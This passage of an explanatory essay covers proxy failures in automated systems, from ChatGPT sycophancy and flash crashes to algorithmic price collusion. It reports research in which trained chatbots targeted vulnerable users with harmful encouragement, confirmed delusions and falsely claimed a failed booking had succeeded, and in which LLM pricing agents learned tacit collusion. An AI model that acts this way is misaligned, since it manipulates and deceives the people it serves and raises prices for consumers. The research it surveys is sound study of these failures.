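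Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block launches, because they see only the models that OpenAI releases. OpenAI also still faces commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.

### Approval from a vulnerable few

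A model trained on users' approval could learn to behave well with most people and badly with those who reward bad behavior, which would be worse than flattering everyone slightly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with small models of that time. Another AI model played the users and gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained version, and repeated the process.

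In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2 percent gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. The model learned to identify that 2 percent from descriptions of their character and to encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice.

A hypothetical example shows why an A/B test might favour such a model. Suppose the new version raises approval among the vulnerable 2 percent of users from 20 to 90 percent, while approval among the other 98 percent stays at 80 percent. The test would show overall approval rising from 78.8 to 80.2 percent, with the whole increase coming from the users the model is harming.

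The original model and the one trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In a flight-booking task, however, the model trained on filtered data learned to talk people out of the trip, whereas the model trained without filtering had learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded.

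The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can arise from ordinary training on ratings. It doesn't show how often the targeting happens with real people, and its conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Companies also combine user ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study defined a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such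 conversations daily.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when people appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment, often expressing regret. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Asking for ratings later would therefore help with messages people regret sending, but much less with delusions they still hold.

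People chose whether to give these ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classification is also approximate. The software came within one level of human judges more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so it could often confuse moderate with severe cases. Even so, the direction of the result is a concern for anyone who trains on raw approval.

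Companies usually train on ratings indirectly, through a preference model, software that predicts which answer people would favour. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best answer to each. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the model didn't show the bias in the raw ratings but didn't correct the problem either.

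### Very long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions the subject, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. A test that scores only the first reply would miss this failure.

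The effect of sycophancy can also build up even if the chatbot never becomes more sycophantic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they have made a great discovery, and treats each encouraging reply as twice as likely if the discovery is real. One reply raises the estimate to 2 percent, five raise it to 24 percent, and ten raise it to 91 percent. This reasoning is valid if the chatbot is honest, but if it would have encouraged the person either way, the replies contain no information and the estimate should have stayed at 1 percent.

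*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this loop in 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, with a user who updates beliefs perfectly but doesn't suspect flattery. The user very rarely became convinced of a falsehood when the chatbot was impartial, but did so more often as sycophancy increased. Real people can become suspicious or ask a friend, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

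*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found the same patterns in the chat logs of people who had been through such episodes. In 37.5 percent of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user, for example by describing an idea as worth billions. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone wrong, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. In the broader sample from Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for false beliefs grew as most of the affected conversations went on. Dependence on Claude for moral judgments or decisions usually stayed at the same level.

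Some newer tests cover many exchanges. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which one AI model plays a user for 20 turns and another grades every reply for faults such as reinforcing delusions. Twenty turns may be too few, since severe cases in which Claude confirmed people's fears of persecution typically ran to 30 or 50 exchanges or more. Risk can also be spread over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests of short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Safe responses in difficult multi-conversation tests improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for threats to others. OpenAI simulated these cases itself, and they cover acute danger rather than the slow growth of a false belief.

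### Who noticed, and how long correction took

People noticed both failures even though the main metrics did not show them. A Facebook employee foresaw the problems with reactions, users reported worse feeds within months, and publishers accurately described the incentive. OpenAI's tone team objected to HH before anyone outside the company's tests had used it.

Hindsight makes such warnings look more reliable than they may be. Employees of large companies object to many launches, and few people write about the objections that proved wrong. To know how much weight to give a tester's unease, a company would have to record every objection and check later how often the product caused trouble, which OpenAI could do fairly easily.

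The harm in private conversations was much harder to see. In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. But the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Neither figure measures how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

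| | Facebook's ranking | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble after launch | User surveys, within about six months | Public complaints, almost immediately |
| First substantial repair | Spring 2020, more than two years after launch | April 27, 2025, three days after the release began |
| Later repairs | Angry reaction set to zero in September 2020; wider tests on political posts in August 2021 | New default model in August 2025; GPT-4o withdrawn in February 2026 |

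OpenAI responded faster than Facebook partly because its failure was easy to recognize. Anyone could spot an absurd compliment and post a screenshot of it, but Facebook users couldn't see what their feeds would have looked like under another formula. OpenAI also had a recent version to return to. Facebook could have restored its old weights, but by 2019 publishers and political parties had adapted to the new ones.

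The expected losses from a fix also mattered. Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of interactions, and the angry reaction kept its extra weight until 2020, although removing it turned out to cause no such loss. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, losing the extra daily visits it had brought. It kept the March version as the default for more than three months. That version was also too flattering, but it was better at mathematics and coding than the previous one.

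## Reconstructions of market crashes

On May 6, 2010, a proxy that a fund company used to sell stock futures failed in 13 minutes, and the price recovered in the next 23 minutes. By comparison, Facebook took more than two years to begin repairing its ranking formula, and OpenAI took three days to begin repairing its update. Exchanges record the time of every trade, so investigators could later follow the crash almost second by second, but they still disagree about its cause.

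### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

Waddell & Reed, an American mutual fund company, decided to sell E-minis to protect shares it owned against a fall in the market. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so a gain from selling them would offset a loss on the shares. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the CFTC and the SEC, the futures and stock market regulators, puts the order at 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A program sold the contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

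Traders were already nervous. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) described worsening economic news from Europe and said that sellers were having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon.

The program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. Among the first to buy were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers complete trades within thousandths or millionths of a second. The term has no legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) therefore identified these traders by their behaviour on the previous three days, and found 16 accounts that traded enormous amounts but never held much for long. These accounts bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, and then some of them began to sell aggressively.

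At about 2:42 the price began dropping steeply. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the 16 accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading in the E-mini, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Many were selling to one another, which Kirilenko and colleagues call a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1 percent since 2:32.

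At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard's software checks whether filling the waiting orders would move the price too far because there are too few orders on the other side. For the E-mini, the limit was 6 index points, about half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

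Some shares reached their most extreme prices after the futures had begun to recover. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a study also called *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors who had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

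### Volume as a proxy for liquidity

The fund company needed buyers who would keep its contracts, and its program used trading volume as a proxy for this kind of liquidity. Four days after the crash, the exchange's own report, CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), also listed volume among its indicators of liquidity. It noted that volume in the E-mini had reached nearly eight times that of a rival fund at the peak of the incident. Around that time, buy orders in the E-mini had almost disappeared.

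Volume rises each time a contract changes owner, so a contract that passes through ten traders in a minute adds ten to volume, though at most one of those traders intends to keep it. The fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, which allowed the program to sell another 2,430, about twelve times the fast traders' net purchases.

The program's own sales also raised the volume that determined its next sales. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading within that minute, including the original sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 9% of that minute's total volume in the next, or 900 + 0.09 × m × S contracts. Suppose also that lasting buyers will buy 1,500 contracts a minute without a large fall in price. The table shows how many contracts the program sells.

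| Minute | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,143 | 1,710 | 2,034 |
| 3 | 1,209 | 2,439 | 3,463 |
| 4 | 1,226 | 3,095 | 5,263 |
| 5 | 1,231 | 3,686 | 7,532 |
| Eventually | 1,233 | 9,000 | No limit |

The number of lasting buyers is the same in every column. When each contract changes hands three times, the program settles at a pace those buyers can handle. When each contract changes hands ten times, the program sells faster than they can handle in the second minute and eventually sells six times as much as they want. Above about 11 times, 0.09 × m is greater than 1, and sales keep accelerating until the order is complete.

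The numbers in the table are invented, but the real ones suggest a large effect. Volume on the three previous days averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9 percent of that volume, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes, but it finished in about 19 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that volume during the crash and recovery rose by 14 times the size of the order. If the order had caused the whole increase, m would have been 14, but it can't have, because thousands of other traders were reacting to the same falling prices.

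The program sold about 35,000 contracts during the 13 minutes of decline, or 2,600 a minute. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes a firm that sold and never bought between 2:32 and 2:51, which matches the program. It must therefore have sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes after the pause, at more than twice the earlier rate, while the price was rising. Sellers as a group also kept selling during the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues examined accounts whose net sales by the end of the day came to at least 15 percent of their trading. These accounts sold 84,000 contracts net during the fall and 110,000 during the recovery. The corresponding group of buyers took only 50,000 during the fall but all 110,000 during the recovery. High volume after the pause did coincide with plenty of buyers, but the program could not distinguish it from the high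 volume during the fall.

Earlier trades had given little warning. According to Nautilus, firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. The joint report found that the company had made a sale of this size in the 12 months before May 6, but it had combined manual trading with several programs that used price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. That sale was therefore weak evidence that a program using only volume would be safe. A replay of old market data wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because recorded volume doesn't rise when a simulated program sells. The booksellers' pricing rules looked harmless against a fixed rival price for the same reason.

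### The dispute over the cause

Chilton took the joint report to mean that there was "no one culprit". Researchers and prosecutors have since argued over four candidates.

The joint report's account begins with the large sale, which was the biggest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of 2010. Aldrich and colleagues examined E-mini orders at millisecond intervals and concluded that an order this large, sold so disruptively into an already unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash. FOW reported the company's defence that markets normally absorb such trades easily. The company's 35,000 contracts also made up only 37 percent of what the lasting sellers sold during the decline. The data company Nanex went further and argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) had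 access to the seller's own trades for *The Flash Crash*, a third study of that name. They found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which accept the best available price at once.

The fast traders' 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. In the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change how they responded to price movements when prices fell on May 6. They have been criticized for selling just when buyers were scarcest, and shortly before the pause they did sell about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

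The fast traders' ordinary behaviour may still make markets fragile. In the three days before May 6, they made 34 percent of all purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58 percent of the last 100 such purchases before the price rose. They were buying the last contracts at the lower price just ahead of slower traders. Kirilenko and colleagues think this makes it riskier for slower firms to keep offering to buy and sell, so those firms hold less and withdraw sooner in a crisis. The researchers couldn't measure this effect because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. On May 6, the fast traders' share of those last purchases fell to 39 percent.

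Prosecutors added a third suspect in 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them. His large sell orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell, and the CFTC claimed that he had directly contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't show that his orders were necessary for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused it. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, but found almost no relationship between such orders and later prices. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to these orders. Spoofing can work only if other traders use displayed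 orders as a proxy for what people intend to sell.

Menkveld and Yueshen blame fragmentation, the spread of trading over many separate venues. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect these venues by buying where a price is low and reselling where it is higher, so a seller in one market can reach buyers in all of them. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller meets only the local buyers, who may be few. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices for the same stock drifted apart between venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were the first to crash. A study by Ananth Madhavan, summarized by the CFA Institute, also found that fragmentation helps explain which prices moved most. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence only suggestive. Arbitrageurs might have withdrawn because they expected trouble, in which case the gaps between prices would be an early symptom.

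Fragmentation and the large sale are compatible explanations. A sale that is harmless when arbitrageurs pass it on to other markets can overwhelm the buyers if it stays in one market, which would explain why similar orders had caused no trouble before. On present evidence, the most convincing account is that fragmentation and the sale together caused the crash, and fast traders made the fall steeper.

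Only part of the crash was a proxy failure. The fund company's program treated volume as liquidity, which the company could have fixed on its own by setting a minimum price or a limit on speed. The rest came from interactions between traders who each followed their usual rules: fast traders exchanged contracts, arbitrageurs withdrew, and ordinary investors sold automatically. The loop in the table needs both parts, because volume would have remained a tolerable guide if traders had not passed contracts around so quickly, and their trading would not have sped up the program if it had ignored volume.

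### The limits of a single crash

Nobody can rerun May 6 without the large sale. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts also can't see the code of the programs that traded that day, and that several possible causes were present together. Their comparison with August 9, 2011, does show that heavy message traffic alone is not enough to cause a flash crash. Markets were similarly tense that day, and traffic in orders and cancellations at the exchange reached a record, but no flash crash occurred.

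Even the recovery has two possible explanations. The five-second pause came right before it, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend such pauses partly for this reason. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been increasingly delayed since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause and the labels came too close together for us to tell from the timing which explanation is right.

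Simulations let researchers vary one cause at a time. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 percent that reverses within 30 minutes. Such crashes appeared when the simulated market included fast traders, but never when all traders were slow. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) simulated a seller like the one in 2010. Whether a crash followed depended critically on the seller's share of the volume and the time between its orders, which fits the arithmetic of the volume loop. These results show that a mechanism can produce a crash under the rules the researchers chose, but they can't show that it did so in 2010.

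A second real event, on October 15, 2014, is more informative. Between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and recovered, with no important news in those minutes. Five US agencies reconstructed the episode in 2015 and found no single cause. They also found no order comparable to the 75,000-contract one, so a market can behave like this without such an order. Volume was again very high while there were very few outstanding orders, and in some trades the same firm was both buyer and seller, which adds to volume without changing who owns anything.

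### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Portfolio insurance, the strategy that became dangerous in October 1987, was used by many pension funds and other large investors to limit losses. The investor follows a formula that calls for selling as prices drop and buying back as they rise, rather than buying a contract that pays out when the market falls. If the market keeps falling, the investor ends up mostly in cash and the losses stop. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares.

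The method is sound for one fund, provided it can sell at about the current price. That price is then a good proxy for what the fund will receive. When many funds use the method, each one's sales lower the price for the rest, and the lower price leads them all to sell more.

In January 1988, a presidential commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady reported on the crash. It estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 to $90 billion of shares, and that a typical formula required selling about 20 percent of a portfolio after the market had fallen 10 percent. At that rate, a single fund with $1 billion sells $20 million of shares for each 1 percent fall. Suppose it takes sales of $2.4 billion to push the market down another 1 percent. If bad news lowers prices by 3 percent, this fund's selling increases the fall to about 3.03 percent.

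Funds with $60 billion sell $1.2 billion for each 1 percent fall in the market. Those sales lower the price by another half a percent, which leads to more sales. An initial fall of 3 percent therefore grows to 3/(1 − 0.5), or 6 percent. If frightened buyers retreat, so that $1.5 billion of sales is enough to move the market 1 percent, the total becomes 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15 percent. A test that replays old prices would miss this feedback, because old prices do not react to the sales.

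In the three days before the weekend of October 17, the market fell about 10 percent. The commission calculated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by then, and that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming and had reason to sell first. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 percent. Futures traded far below the value of the shares they represented, so insurers received much less than their formulas assumed.

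The commission blamed mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual fund groups. Sceptics replied that markets with little portfolio insurance, including Australia and Hong Kong, fell even further that month. This is a strong objection to the claim that portfolio insurance caused the worldwide fall, but a weaker one to the claim that insurers worsened that Monday's fall in New York, since there are records of how much they sold and when.

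The economist Sanford Grossman identified another reason nobody saw the danger in time. When investors buy protection from others, its price rises with demand, so everyone can see how many want it, but there is no such price when each investor follows a private formula. Investors could therefore check that the method suited their own portfolio, but not how many others would be selling at the same time. Many investors gave up the method after the crash.

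### Circuit breakers and their record

The Brady commission also recommended circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large price move. American exchanges introduced them in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, about 12 percent at the time, would stop trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two.

The thresholds were proxies for panic, and they became worse proxies as the market rose over the years, because a given number of points became a smaller percentage. By October 27, 1997, the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but this was only 4.5 percent of the Dow. Trading stopped that afternoon for the first time under the rules, resumed, and soon stopped again for the rest of the day. The Dow was down 7.2 percent, less than a third of the loss on the day that had inspired the rule. The next year, regulators replaced the points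 with percentages and set the first threshold at 10 percent.

In 2010 the broad market was down 9 to 10 percent at its lowest point, just short of the threshold for a market-wide halt, so only the exchange's five-second safeguard took effect, and only in futures. A market-wide halt would also have been too broad a response to mispricing in individual stocks, such as Accenture's price of one cent. Such prices came from stub quotes, which were extremely low or high offers that firms posted to satisfy a duty to quote some price, without expecting anyone to accept them. The exchanges cancelled trades at least 60 percent away from earlier prices, and the SEC banned stub quotes later that year.

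Regulators also added limits for individual shares. Since 2013, American shares may trade only within a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the band is usually 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Under the market-wide rule, which now uses the S&P 500, a fall of 7 or 13 percent stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

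The new bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when prices plunged at the opening. The SEC's staff counted nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. Each pause followed its rule, but together the pauses made this difficult by repeatedly stopping trading in the funds or the shares they held. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

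In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent rule halted trading across the American stock market on four days. Trading resumed each time, but on March 16 the S&P 500 still closed 12 percent down. The fall reflected real news, so there was less reason to expect a quick recovery like the one in 2010. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

China's stock market circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on the first day and again on the fourth, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Investors who see the limit approaching have a reason to sell before trading stops, and their selling brings the limit closer.

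A halt in one market can also disrupt another. On October 7, 2016, the British pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading and quickly recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements investigated and listed a pause in Chicago's pound futures trading among the factors that seemed to have contributed. Some dealers used the futures price to set their own prices, and they cut back their trading when it was unavailable.

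A pause gives buyers time to return, but it doesn't fix the programs that are selling. After the five-second pause in 2010, the fund company's program went back to selling 9 percent of the volume. Paulin and colleagues estimated how much time regulators would have to step in once a flash crash begins to spread between funds that own the same assets. Their results suggest that precautions may work better than intervening during the crash. For a program like the one in 2010, these could include a minimum price, a maximum number of contracts per minute, or the tests that some regulators now require before a trading program is used.

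## Simulations and market data on pricing algorithms

Some pricing algorithms learn from experience, changing their behaviour according to what has been profitable, whereas the two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. These algorithms may take months or years to raise prices, while the trading programs of May 2010 did their damage within minutes. In a competitive market, one algorithm can't raise prices alone, because its seller would lose customers. Economists worry that several such algorithms will learn tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to punish a price cut.

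### Simulated sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most today, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

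The algorithms set prices by a method called Q-learning. Each one can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the period before. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation, with profit counting 5 percent less for each period of delay. After every period, the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

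new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

The next row corresponds to the prices the two firms just charged, and α sets how fast the algorithm learns. In the main experiment, α was 0.15. If the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.40, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.40), or about 6.06.

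Most of the time, the algorithm charges the price with the highest estimate in its row. It also tries random prices, very often at first and then less and less. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was still 67 percent after 100,000 periods but about 2 percent after a million.

The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each combination of settings, and stopped a pair once neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average. They measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level (0 percent) towards the monopoly level (100 percent). The average was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination of settings, and 85 percent in the main experiment. The average fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

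Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both algorithms had been charging 1.78, the most common outcome among pairs that settled on the same price, the rival cut its own price by about 13 percent in the next period, to 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the algorithm that was forced to cut its price lost more profit than it gained.

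When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, so that they couldn't react to a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level. The same happened when the algorithms were set to maximize only current-period profit. This is good evidence that punishment for price cuts sustains the high prices.

High prices can also come from a mistake that two copies of an algorithm share. Suppose two sellers use the same algorithm, each has a cost of $10 per unit, and 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both copies happen to try $12 together, and each earns $100. Then both try $18, and each earns $400. Each copy now rates $18 above $12, but neither has tested $17 against a rival at $18, which would earn $700. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether results like those of Calvano and colleagues reflect coordination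 or are a by-product of how the algorithms explore. A shared mistake is an unlikely explanation for Calvano's main result, because those algorithms did meet lower prices in the price-cut experiment and responded to them. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each algorithm had found the best possible reply to the other.

Other learning methods often behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had settled near the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices close to the ceiling against a copy of itself. Calvano and colleagues had found high prices even for identical products, so the learning method probably explains more of the difference than the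 market does. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle at the competitive level, so a short test would exaggerate the harm they cause.

The most common practical objection to the simulations is that training takes too long. At one price every five minutes, the 850,000 periods of training would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. But most of what an algorithm learned was specific to the one it trained with. When the researchers matched each algorithm with a trained algorithm from another pair, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

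### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find cheap petrol. Rival stations' software can read the same reports. According to trade publications, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to the stations in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as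 an adopter if at least two of these four patterns had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy new software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having a better manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters often help their stations pay for new technology. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average.

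But margins rose only at stations with local rivals. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with areas where none did. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent for areas where all stations adopted, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern.

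The increase was also slow. A January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which identified adopters slightly differently, reports that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in the local market had adopted the software. A station owner who tried the software against a rival without it would have seen no increase, however long the trial lasted. If both stations had tried it for six months, they would probably have seen none either.

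In markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment for price cuts in the simulations.

It is harder to be sure that software caused it. One of the four signs of adoption is a quick response to rivals, which is also how a station deters price cuts. If two human managers began to match each other's cuts, the method might count both stations as adopters. This is unlikely to be the general explanation because the breaks are concentrated in mid-2017, but some stations may be misclassified. Predicting adoption from brands also has a weakness, because headquarters that helped pay for software may have changed their pricing policy at the same time.

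Better forecasting could also explain high margins. Harrington (2022) shows in a model that pricing software from an outside developer can harm consumers without reducing competition, by making prices follow changes in demand more closely. This should also help stations without rivals, yet their margins did not rise.

Fast reactions alone may be enough to raise prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models firms whose software responds automatically to rivals' prices. A competitor has less reason to cut its price because it knows the software will respond before the cut wins many customers. In this model, all firms can obtain higher prices even if only one has the better technology. The German data fit that result poorly, because margins did not rise when only some stations adopted the software. Fast software on both sides could still explain the eventual increase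 in margins, but it less easily explains why the increase took a year.

Many stations may also have used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. A shared supplier could pass information between competitors, or its algorithm could treat them alike. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to distinguish these possibilities, and say they know of no direct evidence that any brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively.

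The simulations also explain the one-year delay less well than they seem to. A station that changes its price ten times a day sets only about 3,650 prices in a year, less than half a percent of the 850,000 periods in Calvano's experiment. If the German software learned to avoid price cuts, it must have learned much faster than simple Q-learning, perhaps by training on old data. The comparison between stations with and without rivals is the strongest evidence that competition wasn't working normally, but the evidence that the algorithms learned to collude is weaker.

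### Language-model agents

A language model doesn't need a training period in each market, because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. At five minutes per period, that would last 25 hours.

Each agent saw its costs and the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also got the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The researchers told it to maximize long-run profit but didn't mention collusion or say that its rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

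The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both asked the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the second that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. The second version gave the agents no new information, since agents given the first version also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

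The difference seems to come partly from the agents' reasoning about avoiding price wars. Agents with the first instructions mentioned price wars more often in their plans, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so this reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

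An instruction can also lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that were told to avoid tacit collusion, but not how, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the ordinary competitive level. The instruction is easy to add, but a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to use it.

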